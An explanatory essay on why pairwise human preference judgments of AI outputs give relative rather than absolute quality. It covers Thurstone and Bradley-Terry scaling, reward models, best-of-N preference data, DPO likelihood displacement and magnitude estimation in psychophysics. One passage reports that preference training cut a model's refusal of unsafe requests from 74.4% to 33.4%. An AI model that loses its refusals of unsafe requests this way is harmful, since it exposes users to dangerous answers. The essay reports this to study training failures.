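# Recovering absolute rather than merely relative human judgments of AI output quality

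## What does a choice between two outputs reveal, and what does it leave out?

Developers of AI systems rely on people to judge the answers, summaries, pictures and code those systems produce. Most of these judgments are paired comparisons, in which a rater sees two outputs for the same request and picks the better one. Developers combine the choices of many raters to rank competing systems. They also use the choices to train reward models, which learn to score outputs in line with the raters' preferences. A developer can then use those scores to train another model, such as a chatbot, toward outputs that people prefer. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

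Paired comparison comes from psychophysics, the study of how people judge what they perceive. Researchers in that field worked out in the 1920s how to turn choices into numbers. Those numbers place items relative to one another, but they do not show where the acceptability threshold is, which is the lowest quality a judge would accept.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how much paracetamol an adult can safely take in a day. The usual limit is 4 grams, but one answer gives 10 grams and the other gives 20. A careful rater will pick the first because it is less dangerous, and the dataset will record "first answer better than second". The entry would be the same if both answers had given the correct limit and the second had only left out a minor warning.

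Real preference data contain many pairs like the first one. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, examined PKU-SafeRLHF, a public set of preference pairs that developers use to train models to refuse harmful requests. The "chosen" answer in each pair is only the safer of the two, and a language model, GPT-4o-mini, classified 82.2% of the chosen answers as unsafe. In a second dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, raters had rejected answers for being less helpful, and 87.2% of the rejected answers were classified as safe. A different judge or safety policy would change these percentages somewhat. But even if the raters made no mistakes, a model trained as if "chosen" meant "safe" can learn to treat unsafe answers as safe.

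Some comparison schemes let the rater reject both outputs. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, offers four buttons: the first answer is better, the second is better, tie, and both are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, counted 1,795,852 votes from May 2023 to August 2024, and 17.0% of them were "both are bad". In their model, a voter perceives qualities q₁ and q₂ and has a threshold t. If both qualities are below t, the voter rejects both answers; otherwise the voter prefers the better one. Without the fourth button, the voter just picks the answer with the higher quality, so t has no effect on the data. The rate of rejection can also change separately from the preference between models. For the same pairs of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points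 a month, while in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. A dataset of forced choices would probably not have shown any change.

### Thurstone's case for comparisons

In *The Measurement of Value* (1954), the psychologist Louis L. Thurstone, who helped make paired comparison a method of measurement, uses handwriting to illustrate the problem with judging one item at a time. A person who judges a single specimen must put its quality into words, and "people vary tremendously in their use of superlatives", so one person may call "excellent" what another calls "decent". Asking which of two specimens is better avoids this problem because the answer does not require describing how good either one is.

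Thurstone noted in the 1920s that a judge in a slightly generous mood will see a little more excellence than usual in both specimens. Comparing the two largely cancels out this generosity, along with habitual severity and any private idea of what "good" ought to mean. Removing whatever affects both items equally is the method's great strength, but it also removes the threshold, because the rater's standard of acceptability applies equally to both.

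In one of Thurstone's experiments, high school students compared criminal and moral offences in pairs, judging which was more serious, before and after they watched a film about the life of a gambler. Gambling stood much higher afterwards on the scale derived from their choices. The procedure could detect this change because gambling had moved relative to the other offences. If the film had made the students equally more severe toward every offence on the list, their choices and the resulting scale would have stayed the same.

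### From a share of wins to a distance

The theory behind these scales is the law of comparative judgment, which Thurstone set out in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). It starts from the observation that a person shown the same two specimens on different occasions does not always pick the same one. Thurstone concluded that the impression a specimen makes varies from one occasion to the next, and he used the deliberately neutral term "discriminal process" for whatever goes on in the observer. The most frequent impression gives the specimen its scale value, S. The standard deviation of the impressions is its discriminal dispersion, σ, which is large for an ambiguous specimen.

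A judge comparing two outputs forms an impression of each and picks the one that seems better at that moment. Because these impressions vary, two outputs of nearly equal quality produce impressions that overlap heavily, and each wins about half the time. As the difference in quality grows, the impressions overlap less and the weaker output wins less often. The share of wins can therefore be used to measure the difference in quality between the two outputs.

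To make the conversion, Thurstone took the impressions of each specimen to follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. The difference between two such impressions is then normal as well. Its average is S₁ − S₂, and the share of comparisons that specimen 1 wins is the part of the curve above zero. Reading the normal table backwards turns this share into a number of standard deviations, x₁₂. A share of 50% gives 0, a share of 84% gives about 1, and a share below 50% gives a negative number. The law in full is

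S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

where ρ is the correlation between the two impressions within one judgment. The generous mood described above makes ρ positive. Contrast, where a fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse, makes it negative.

In this form the law has too many unknowns, since every new pair brings its own ρ. Thurstone went through five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. If ρ is the same for all pairs, five specimens are enough: they yield ten observed shares for nine unknowns. The simplest version, Case V, assumes that ρ is zero and that all specimens have the same dispersion. With that common dispersion as the unit of the scale, the law shrinks to

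S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 · x₁₂

Thurstone recommended this only for "rather coarse scaling", but it is still used. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, 2017) uses it to scale image quality, and sets the unit so that a distance of 1 means people choose the better image 75% of the time. A distance of 2 then means they choose it 91% of the time.

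Their example has three versions of an image and 30 comparisons for each pair. The second version beats the first 27 times and the third beats the second 23 times. By the formula, 27 wins in 30 put the second version 1.90 units above the first, and 23 wins in 30 put the third another 1.08 units higher. With the first version at 0, the others land at 1.90 and 2.98. These positions predict that the third version will beat the first about 98% of the time, and in the example it wins all 30. (Taken alone, a unanimous result would imply an infinite distance, which is one reason why Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk fit all the counts jointly.)

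The zero in this example is arbitrary. Distances alone cannot determine where a scale begins, so the analyst has to choose a value for one item, as Thurstone did when he took the scale value of one specimen as the origin. If the first image started at 100, the others would stand at 101.90 and 102.98, and every predicted win rate would be the same. We therefore can't tell from the win rates whether all three images are superb or unfit to show anyone.

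### The Bradley-Terry model and how a reward model learns from it

Reward models mostly use a close relative of Thurstone's law, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each item a positive strength p, and the chance that item i beats item j is

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

Writing each strength as p = eʳ, where r is a score that may be positive or negative, turns this into

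P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ))

so that the chance depends only on the difference between the scores. What separates the two models is the assumed noise. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describe each annotator as comparing the true value of each answer plus a personal bias. If the biases follow a normal curve, Thurstone's model results. If they follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the result is Bradley-Terry.

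Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, describes the standard way to build a reward model. The developer takes a language model and attaches a small extra layer, which converts the model's internal state at the end of a text into a single number. The model reads the request (the prompt) together with the answer that the rater chose, and produces a score. It then does the same with the rejected answer. The training loss for the pair is

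loss = −log [ 1 / (1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected)) ]

which is large when the rejected answer has the higher score and approaches zero as the chosen answer pulls ahead. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss over the dataset.

A typical preference dataset has too few comparisons to estimate a separate score for each answer. Sun and colleagues point out that a ranking of 130 chatbots on Chatbot Arena could draw on more than 26,000 matches per chatbot, whereas an answer in a typical preference dataset takes part in one comparison. The reward model therefore has to find features of the text that correlate with winning, which also lets it score answers that no rater has seen.

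Suppose the two answers to a prompt receive scores of 3 and 1. The difference is 2, so the predicted chance that the first answer wins is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%. Scores of −5 and −7 also differ by 2, so they give the same prediction and, if the rater chose the first answer, the same loss of 0.127. Training therefore doesn't favour either pair of scores. A positive score doesn't show that an answer is good, and the 10-gram paracetamol answer could easily receive a 3.

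Descriptions of reward models sometimes blur the distinction between relative and absolute quality. Lambert writes that these models output the probability that an input is "of high quality", though he adds that this means being the chosen answer in a pair. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) is stricter. It states that a single Bradley-Terry score has no probabilistic meaning of its own, and that a developer who wants to use it for a purpose such as blocking unsafe answers must first convert scores into calibrated probabilities.

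In one setting, a score of zero does have a meaning, though not a helpful one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that if the winning and losing answers to a prompt are independent, a score that fits the data is the logarithm of how common the answer is among winners divided by how common it is among losers. An answer then scores zero when it is equally common among winners and losers. In a dataset where most winners are harmful, such an answer is merely typical of the harmful ones. Training does not enforce even this zero, because any constant can still be added to the scores.

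### What kind of scale comparisons produce

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, by the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946), introduced the standard vocabulary for this problem. It sorts scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing the information they carry. It describes three types of scale, besides those whose numbers are only labels, like the numbers on football shirts.

| Scale | Permitted change to the numbers | Example | A statement that has meaning |
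|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Anything that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | A is above B |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive constant, add any constant | Temperature in Celsius | The gap from A to B is twice the gap from C to D |
| Ratio | Multiply by a positive constant only | Length, weight | A is twice B |

According to Stevens, a scale is not a ratio scale if adding a constant to every value leaves it just as useful. Adding a constant to every Bradley-Terry score does not change the predicted choices, so a score of 4 does not mean twice the quality of a score of 2.

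The strengths p can all be multiplied by a constant, but a constant can't be added to them, so their ratios are meaningful: if pᵢ is twice pⱼ, item i beats item j two times out of three. But these ratios describe only the odds of winning. The scale's zero is the strength of an item that would never beat anything, and it is unrelated to the point at which a rater would accept an output.

Stevens thought that psychologists seldom needed a true zero. He argued that the attributes they measure usually vary little compared with their total amount, as everyday temperatures do, and that nobody needs to define zero intelligence to test schoolchildren. AI outputs fit that description less well, because the line between usable and unusable often falls in the middle of the range that raters see.

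Simple counts of wins give only an ordinal scale, as Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk note. Turning them into an interval scale, where distances are meaningful, depends on the assumed shape of the noise. Suppose a 75% win rate equals a distance of 1 in both Thurstone's model, which assumes a normal curve, and the Bradley-Terry model. An item that wins 99% of the time is then 3.4 units from its rival under Thurstone's model and 4.2 units away under Bradley-Terry. The two models put the items in the same order and nearly agree on distances for close contests, but for lopsided ones the distance depends partly on which model is used.

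Thurstone knew this, and defined the scale as the spacing that makes impressions normally distributed, rather than claiming to have discovered that they are. The definition can be tested, because a spacing that makes the impressions of one specimen normal should do the same for its neighbours. He suggested trying other curves to see whether they fitted worse, and admitted that he had no proof.

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, addresses the same issue for language models. If the assumed relation between score differences and choices is wrong, the inferred rewards are biased. If no particular relation is assumed, the data determine the score differences only up to a transformation that preserves their order. But score differences must also add up, so the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C must equal the difference between A and C. Kallus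 shows that with three or more sufficiently varied answers, this requirement is enough to recover the interval scale without assuming a shape for the noise. A dataset with only one pair per prompt contains no such chains, so recovering the scale from it still requires an assumption about the noise.

Chains of comparisons can also show whether any set of scores fits the raters' choices. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the condition that the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of winning) must sum to zero around any closed loop of comparisons. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time. Each result is a log-odds of 1, so A has to beat C with a log-odds of 2, which is 88%. If raters prefer A to C only 60% of the time, no set of scores can reproduce all three results. Training will still produce scores. According to Pukdee and colleagues, these are the closest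 available fit, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data, so they depend partly on which comparisons the developer collected.

Passing the check doesn't guarantee quality either. A rater who consistently favours short answers or familiar formats will pass it, but can still rank the worse answer higher.

### A separate unknown constant for every prompt

So far the missing zero has been a single number, but a reward model has a separate missing zero for each prompt. This is because raters normally compare answers to the same prompt, rather than, say, a poem with a piece of tax advice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, gives a one-line proof that adding any quantity c(x) that depends only on the prompt x to the scores leaves every predicted choice unchanged.

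Raters' choices between answers to the same prompt don't determine how answers to different prompts rank. If the scores 3 and 1 from above belong to two answers to one prompt, and −5 and −7 to two answers to another, the first prompt's answers appear much better. But adding 10 to both of the second prompt's scores makes them 5 and 3, which fit the raters' choices equally well and put its weaker answer level with the first prompt's stronger one. The scores therefore form an interval scale within each prompt at best.

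A trained reward model still gives definite scores for both prompts, because the same network scores everything and each prompt's constant has to take some value. That value comes from the network's initial weights, its design and the way it generalises, and no rater made a judgment that bears on it directly. A developer who applies one cut-off score to all prompts is relying on these accidental constants.

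Video quality researchers have met the same difficulty. Hammou, Krasula and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming across viewing conditions*, collected 25,762 paired comparisons of compressed videos made from 16 source clips. Observers only compared versions of the same clip, so the team had to scale each clip separately. To make the scales comparable, they gave the reference version of every clip, which had no visible compression flaws, a score of 10 and treated all other scores as distances below it. This works because "no visible flaw" plausibly means the same thing for a cartoon as for a street scene. Questions put to a chatbot have no flawless reference answer that could be used in this way.

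Raters could also compare outputs across prompts. Sun and colleagues argue that restricting comparisons to a single prompt has no inherent advantage, and that cross-prompt comparisons can produce better reward models. Such comparisons would link the separate scales and replace the many unknown constants with one. Further comparisons between outputs could not determine that constant. Determining it takes a different sort of question, such as those in the experiments psychologists later designed to locate a zero point.

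## When is a relative judgment enough, and when is it not?

Developers use reward models mainly to train other models, and for this purpose the unknown constant attached to each prompt does no harm. In the usual form of RLHF, training favours answers with high scores but penalises the model for drifting away from a reference model, normally the version that existed before this stage began. The penalty keeps the model from collapsing onto a few odd answers that the reward model has overrated. For each prompt x, training looks for the policy π, meaning the probability of each possible answer y, that maximises the average of

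r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

where π_ref is the reference model, the logarithm measures drift, and β sets the price of drifting. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the best policy:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Adding a constant c(x) to every score for the prompt multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by e^(c(x)/β), so the factor cancels and the best policy stays the same.

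Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, which the reference model gives equally often, and β is 1. Scores of 3 and 1 give the better answer a probability of e³/(e³ + e¹), or 88%, and so do scores of −5 and −7, because only the difference between the scores matters. Rafailov and colleagues mention that earlier projects shifted the scores to average zero for every prompt, which makes training less noisy. After such a shift, a typical answer scores about zero whether it is excellent or dangerous.

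The constant cancels because the model has to produce some answer, so training depends only on how the possible answers compare. If those answers recommend 10 and 20 grams of paracetamol, training will move the model toward 10 grams. Training can move it toward a refusal or a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces one and the reward model scores it higher.

The sizes of the differences between scores also matter. Doubling the scores from 3 and 1 to 6 and 2 keeps their order but raises the better answer's probability from 88% to 98%. Since β is normally the same for all prompts, a prompt with widely spread scores moves the model further from the reference. Training therefore needs a common unit across prompts, but not a zero point. Bradley-Terry scores have a unit, but it reflects how consistently raters choose, which can differ from how much the choice matters. Suppose 99% of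 raters choose the answer without a spelling mistake, but only 55% choose the answer without a wrong dose because fewer of them notice the error. The spelling mistake then lowers the score by 4.6 units and the wrong dose lowers it by 0.2.

### Choosing answers and ranking systems

Best-of-N, in which a system generates N answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score, requires only the order of the answers. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) argues that a reward model used to improve outputs only has to rank them correctly, because any transformation of the scores that preserves their order leaves the same answer on top. This holds for best-of-N, but the doubling example shows that it does not hold for training with a drift penalty.

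A ranking of AI systems needs no zero either, because it depends only on how their scores compare.

Tests of reward models, too, usually check only the order of answers. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) built its benchmark by having GPT-4 rate answers from 14 language models on a five-point scale, then turning the ratings into pairs and longer lists. Each list has one "winner" that outscored at least two other answers, so an answer rated 2 out of 5 can be a winner if two others got a 1. The lists are harder than the pairs. Starling-RM-34B, one of the better reward models in the test, picked the more helpful answer in 77% of pairs but placed the winner above every loser in only 60% of lists. But even a perfect score on both would not show that a reward model can separate acceptable answers from unacceptable ones.

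### Decisions that need a zero

Best-of-N always returns an answer, but a company might prefer its chatbot to reply that it has no good answer, or to pass the question to a person. To do that, the system has to determine whether its highest-scoring answer is above the acceptability threshold. Returning an answer below the threshold is a false acceptance.

Filtering training data raises the same problem. A developer who wants good examples for a model to imitate could keep the best answer to each prompt. This requires only ranking the answers to that prompt, but it would keep the 10-gram answer. Keeping the highest-scoring tenth of all answers does not solve the problem, because the ranking across prompts depends on each prompt's accidental constant.

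Whether a search needs a zero depends on its stopping rule. A system that generates answers until one is good enough needs a zero to define "good enough". It could instead stop when the improvement from another attempt would probably be worth less than the resources used. That rule requires measuring improvement and resources in the same unit, but it doesn't require a zero. However, the search may then end with an unacceptable answer if further attempts seem unlikely to do much better.

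A relative judgment is not enough to decide whether to release a product. If raters prefer a new medical chatbot to the old one 70% of the time, the new one is probably better, but both may be unfit for patients. The decision depends on how often answers fall below the threshold for acceptable quality and how much harm those answers do, so it requires a scale with both a fixed zero and a common unit.

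### Why "chosen" does not mean "good"

The label "chosen" in a preference dataset means only that an answer was preferred to another, which is easy to forget. Before preference training, developers often train a model to imitate good answers, and Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the chosen answers for this when no suitable reference model is available. Imitation doesn't compare the chosen answer with the rejected one, so it treats every chosen answer as a good example. Most of the chosen answers in PKU-SafeRLHF appear to be unsafe, so a model trained to imitate them would be learning mostly from unsafe examples.

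The same pairs can still be useful as comparisons, because a model can learn what makes one answer better than the other even if neither is worth copying. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that preference training can improve a model even when the chosen answers are weak. It also cites earlier work that used pairs in which both answers were verifiably wrong but the chosen one was less wrong.

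Many developers now build preference pairs by best-of-N sampling. A model generates N answers to a prompt, and a person or another model picks the best one as "chosen". The "rejected" answer is either the worst of the others or a random one. "Chosen" therefore means only "the best of these N attempts". If 1% of a model's answers to a difficult prompt are acceptable, 16 independent attempts will include an acceptable one only 15% of the time. The other 85% of the time, the chosen answer is unacceptable even if the judge makes no mistakes.

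Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what score a reward model learns from such pairs. They start with a simplified case in which the rejected answer is an independent draw from the same model. Let F be the share of the model's answers to the prompt that are no better than answer y. When no single answer is very common, their formula comes to roughly

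r(x, y) ≈ (N − 1) · log F + a constant for the prompt

So the score depends on an answer's rank among the model's own attempts. With N = 4, a middling answer scores about 2.1 below the best, whether the model nearly always gives safe advice or almost never does. When the rejected answer comes from the same batch as the chosen one, the learned scores approach those of the simplified case as N grows.

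A larger N improves the chosen answers, but Pukdee and colleagues show that it doesn't always give better data. It widens the score differences, which makes the order easier to learn, but it also concentrates the comparisons on the extremes and leaves few between middling answers. In a synthetic experiment with 131,072 pairs, reward models trained with N = 2 were up to 10 percentage points more accurate than those trained with N = 8. With few pairs, the larger N did better. On real prompts, a larger N also helped when pairs were scarce, but a smaller N only caught up as the data grew.

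For safety, the most important comparisons are between harmful and acceptable answers. Pukdee and colleagues predict that a reward model will distinguish the two better if the pool contains many mediocre answers between them. They tested this on PKU-SafeRLHF by changing how often answers of different quality entered the pool. Adding answers from around the 15th percentile of quality gave the clearest gain in accuracy, while adding those from around the 85th reduced it substantially. Discarding poor answers early can therefore remove comparisons needed to train a safety model. Even a well-chosen pool does not show at what score answers become harmful.

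### How training can make both answers less likely

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the best policy to express the score through the policy itself:

r(x, y) = β · log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so subtracting one score from the other cancels it. The developer can put the remaining difference into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the language model directly on the pairs.

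In theory, the missing constant causes no trouble here either. Rafailov and colleagues prove that among all sets of scores that differ only by a constant per prompt, exactly one has the form β · log(π/π_ref), because the probabilities must add up to 1. But the data typically contain only two answers per prompt, a tiny part of what the model could write. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, point out that the loss does not change if the log-probabilities of both answers fall by the same amount. The probability these two answers lose then goes to answers outside the data.

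*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives an example from a small model, GPT-2 Medium, trained on 100 pairs. These are the average log-probabilities of whole answers:

| Passes through the data | Chosen | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The difference that DPO aims to increase grew elevenfold, but the typical chosen answer became about 10²⁶ times less likely. The training ran for a thousand passes, far more than developers normally use, but a decline also appears in ordinary training.

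In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues described each training update as raising the probability of the chosen answer and lowering that of the rejected one. In 2024 several groups reported that both probabilities tended to fall. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is harmless if the probability moves to answers that are just as good, but when they trained a model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" often rose sharply. In a larger experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

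The missing constant explains why the loss allows the probabilities to fall, but not why they fall rather than rise. Razin and colleagues attribute the fall to pairs whose answers have similar internal representations in the model, so that lowering the probability of the rejected answer also lowers that of the chosen one. Removing the most similar pairs largely prevented the loss of refusals. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) credits Ren and Sutherland with another explanation, a "squeezing effect" in which lowering the probability of rejected answers concentrates probability on whatever output was already most likely.

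More recent work shows that training length matters. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts. Of the chosen summaries that became less likely during the first pass through the data, 99.63% became even less likely in each of the next three. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's 51.8% of the time after one pass, but only 34.7% after four. A modified loss, which penalises drift more strongly as an answer becomes less likely, kept the win rate near 51% throughout. After one pass, however, the two methods performed almost equally well on standard benchmarks, so a modest fall in probability need not make a model worse. *ACPO* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that process images and text, where the chosen answers briefly gained probability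 under DPO and then lost it.

A common remedy is to add a term to the loss that directly rewards a high probability for the chosen answer. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* reports little decline with such a term, but did not test the same training without the term. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues found that removing similar pairs worked better. Like imitation, the extra term also raises the probability of chosen answers even when they are bad.

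Guo and colleagues instead treat all answers outside the data as one combined answer and include it in the drift penalty, so lowering the scores of both labelled answers changes the loss. In theory this gives the scores a baseline, but the baseline is an answer that wins as often as it loses, and such an answer may still be unacceptable.

*Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) notes that when raters judge one answer at a time, the prompt's constant no longer cancels as it does in comparisons, so the model has to learn it. Such feedback could therefore supply the absolute level that comparisons leave out, provided that raters use their scales consistently.

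### What each use needs

In the table below, "order" means knowing which of two items is better. A common unit means a gain of 1 is worth the same on every prompt, which order alone does not guarantee. A zero marks the acceptability threshold for every prompt.

| Use | What it needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Returning the best of N answers | Order | Only the top position counts |
| Ranking AI systems by wins | Order | A shift in every system's score changes nothing |
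| Training with a drift penalty | Common unit | One β prices drift for all prompts |
| Dividing a computing budget among prompts | Common unit | Gains on different prompts compete |
| Stopping when another attempt costs too much | Common unit, shared with the cost | The likely gain has to exceed the cost |
| Stopping when an answer is good enough | Zero | The best answer so far may still be unacceptable |
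| Returning or withholding an answer | Zero | Every available answer may be unacceptable |
| Selecting examples to imitate | Zero | The best answer to a prompt may be a bad example |
| Releasing a product | Zero and common unit | Both the number and the severity of failures count |

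## Can people give numbers in proportion to what they perceive?

Deciding whether to return or withhold an answer requires a scale with a zero, which comparisons between answers don't provide. One possible remedy is to show people one answer at a time and ask them to rate its quality with a number. In the 1950s Stevens developed a method of this kind, called magnitude estimation, for loudness, brightness and other sensations. He claimed that its numbers form a ratio scale, so that a sound rated 20 seems twice as loud as one rated 10. Psychologists have tested this claim, and linguists have tried the method on the acceptability of sentences, which is closer to the quality of AI outputs.

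### How magnitude estimation works

An experimenter plays a tone, called the standard, and tells the listener to treat its loudness as 10, a number called the modulus. Other tones follow in random order, and the listener gives each a number in proportion to its loudness, such as 20 if it seems twice as loud as the standard or 5 if half as loud. In another version, there is no standard. The listener gives the first tone any number and rates later tones in proportion to their loudness relative to the first.

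People who choose their own first number end up with very different units, so experimenters usually combine the answers with a median or a geometric mean (multiply n answers together and take the nth root). Suppose one listener gives two tones 1 and 2, and another gives them 100 and 800. The ordinary averages are 50.5 and 401, a ratio of almost 8, because the second listener's much larger numbers largely determine both averages. The geometric means are 10 and 40, a ratio of 4, which gives equal weight to the first listener's ratio of 2 and the second listener's ratio of 8.

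Stevens compared such averages with the physical strength of the stimulus and found that they roughly followed a power law:

ψ = k · Iᵃ

Here I is the physical intensity, ψ is the reported magnitude, k depends on the units, and the exponent a depends on the sense involved. Taking logarithms gives log ψ = a · log I + log k, so the averages fall on a straight line with slope a when both axes are logarithmic.

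For the loudness of a 3,000-hertz tone, the exponent is about 0.67 when I is the sound pressure. An increase of 20 decibels multiplies the sound pressure by 10, so it should multiply the reported loudness by 10^0.67, or 4.7. A listener who calls one tone 10 should therefore call a tone 20 decibels higher 47. To seem twice as loud, a tone needs 2^(1/0.67), or 2.8, times the sound pressure, which is an increase of 9 decibels. Other senses have quite different exponents:

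| What people judge | Exponent | Effect of doubling the stimulus on the reported magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a patch of light in the dark | 0.33 | 1.3 times |
| Loudness (sound pressure) | 0.67 | 1.6 times |
| Length of a line | 1 | 2 times |
| Heaviness of a lifted weight | 1.45 | 2.7 times |
| Electric shock through the fingers | 3.5 | 11 times |

Changing the modulus from 10 to 100 should multiply every answer by 10. That changes k but not the exponent or the ratios between answers. So if people follow the instructions, their answers form a ratio scale.

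A good fit to the power law doesn't show that people give numbers in proportion to what they perceive. If people's sense of number is compressed by a power function, so that 100 feels less than ten times as large as 10, their answers will still follow a power law, but with a different exponent. *Comparison of Two Theories of "Ratio" and "Difference" Judgments* (Birnbaum, 1980) traces this idea to the psychologist Fred Attneave and cites later research which found that answers grow, on average, as the perceived ratio raised to the power 1.47. On that estimate, someone who calls one stimulus "seven times" as intense as another perceives a ratio of only 3.8.

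### The dispute over an absolute scale

*Absolute scaling of sensory magnitudes* (Zwislocki and Goodman, 1980) discusses a puzzling result that Stevens obtained in 1956, when he asked 16 listeners to judge the loudness of tones against two different standards. The first time, a 30-decibel tone counted as 1, and the second time, a 120-decibel tone counted as 100. On a ratio scale, the two sets of answers should differ by the same factor at every level. They did near each standard, but farther away they drifted toward a single curve. Stevens suspected that a listener wants to report both that a tone is five times as loud as the standard and that it is "a very loud tone indeed".

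Listeners' numbers also drifted in an experiment that Lawrence Ward published in 1973. They learned at the start that a 56-decibel tone was 10. They then heard the tone repeatedly without its label, and by the end they gave it an average of 2.08. The curve that Stevens's listeners had drifted toward gives almost exactly the same number for that tone.

Zwislocki and Goodman concluded that people have a natural scale on which a given number always goes with the same strength of sensation. They called it absolute because even the unit is fixed. If people who rate AI output had such a scale for quality, they could say once which number is the lowest they would accept, and a developer could apply it to every later output.

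To test the idea, Zwislocki and Goodman dropped the standard and the modulus. They told listeners to pick the number whose size felt equal to the loudness of each tone, to answer quickly, and to ignore their earlier answers. They ran six series of experiments with 78 people in all.

In one series, three groups of six listeners started with different tones, at 6, 36 and 78 decibels above the faintest sound they could hear. The groups that started with louder tones gave higher first numbers. If they had treated the first tone as an arbitrary unit, all three groups would have given it about the same number. In another series, six people heard tones from 6 to 54 decibels and six others heard tones from 30 to 78. The two groups gave nearly the same numbers to the tones that both heard.

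The line experiment is harder to explain away. Twelve children aged five and six, who knew no fractions and hardly any numbers above 99, judged lines between about 1 and 100 centimetres long. On average they gave nearly the same numbers as six adults. For the shortest lines, where the adults used fractions, the children said 1. They could have avoided running out of small numbers by using larger ones for every line, but they didn't. Zwislocki and Goodman suggest that people first learn to match numbers to magnitudes by counting objects, where the unit is fixed, and then use the same link in other judgments.

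These agreements hold only for averages. The geometric standard deviation between people was about 7, so if the average answer to a tone is 10, roughly a third of people will give a number below 1.4 or above 70. Averages of about ten people still agreed within a factor of about 2, but one person could easily answer 10 where another answers 50. Zwislocki and Goodman describe any absolute scales people have as private.

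The psychologist Barbara Mellers replied in 1983 that Zwislocki and Goodman had judged the remaining effects of context to be small without comparing them with anything. Mellers had people judge the darkness of squares filled with dots. *Loci of Contextual Effects in Judgment* (Mellers and Birnbaum, 1982) describes the design. Six squares, with 12 to 90 dots, appeared in two sets. The first set also contained five lighter squares with 14 to 23 dots, and the second contained five darker ones with 47 to 77. A square with 40 dots was therefore the third darkest of 11 in the first set but the eighth darkest in the second.

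In the 1982 experiment, 363 people compared the squares with a standard, and the numbers they gave to the six shared squares depended on which set they saw. They also gave much larger numbers when the examples in the instructions went up to 900 than when they stopped at 300. Mellers then removed the standard, the modulus and the examples. *Weight of Evidence Supports One Operation for "Ratios" and "Differences" of Heaviness* (Mellers, Davis and Birnbaum, 1984) reports that the same squares still received quite different numbers in the two sets, and that the ratios between those numbers changed too. The effect was about as large as in ordinary magnitude estimation.

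Zwislocki answered that Mellers's conditions had biased the judgments. He wrote that to establish an absolute scale "it is sufficient to find one set of conditions" in which it appears, and that failures under other conditions don't refute it. He pointed out that even physical laws hold only under specified conditions. Mellers objected that a theory defended in this way could never fail a test. The comparison with physics would be more convincing if Zwislocki had named the right conditions in advance. He did suggest that showing all the squares at once might have caused the bias, but Mellers and Birnbaum cite earlier work that found similar effects when people saw the items one at a time.

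Foley, Cross and O'Reilly (1990), in *Pervasiveness and magnitude of context effects*, stayed closer to the original procedure. They projected triangles one at a time and asked 40 students to judge the areas, with no standard or modulus. Four groups started with different ranges of size: 1.5 to 24 square centimetres, 6 to 96, 48 to 768, or 192 to 3,072. Later they judged the other triangles.

The groups' first judgments already differed. According to the lines that Foley and colleagues fitted to them, students who started with the smallest triangles gave a 24-square-centimetre triangle a number of about 4.4. Those who started with the 48-to-768 range gave a 48-square-centimetre triangle about 2.4, which is about half the number for twice the area. The differences persisted when the students moved on to other sizes. Among students who judged the same ten triangles, those who began with the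 smaller five gave numbers at least twice as large, on average, as those who began with the larger five.

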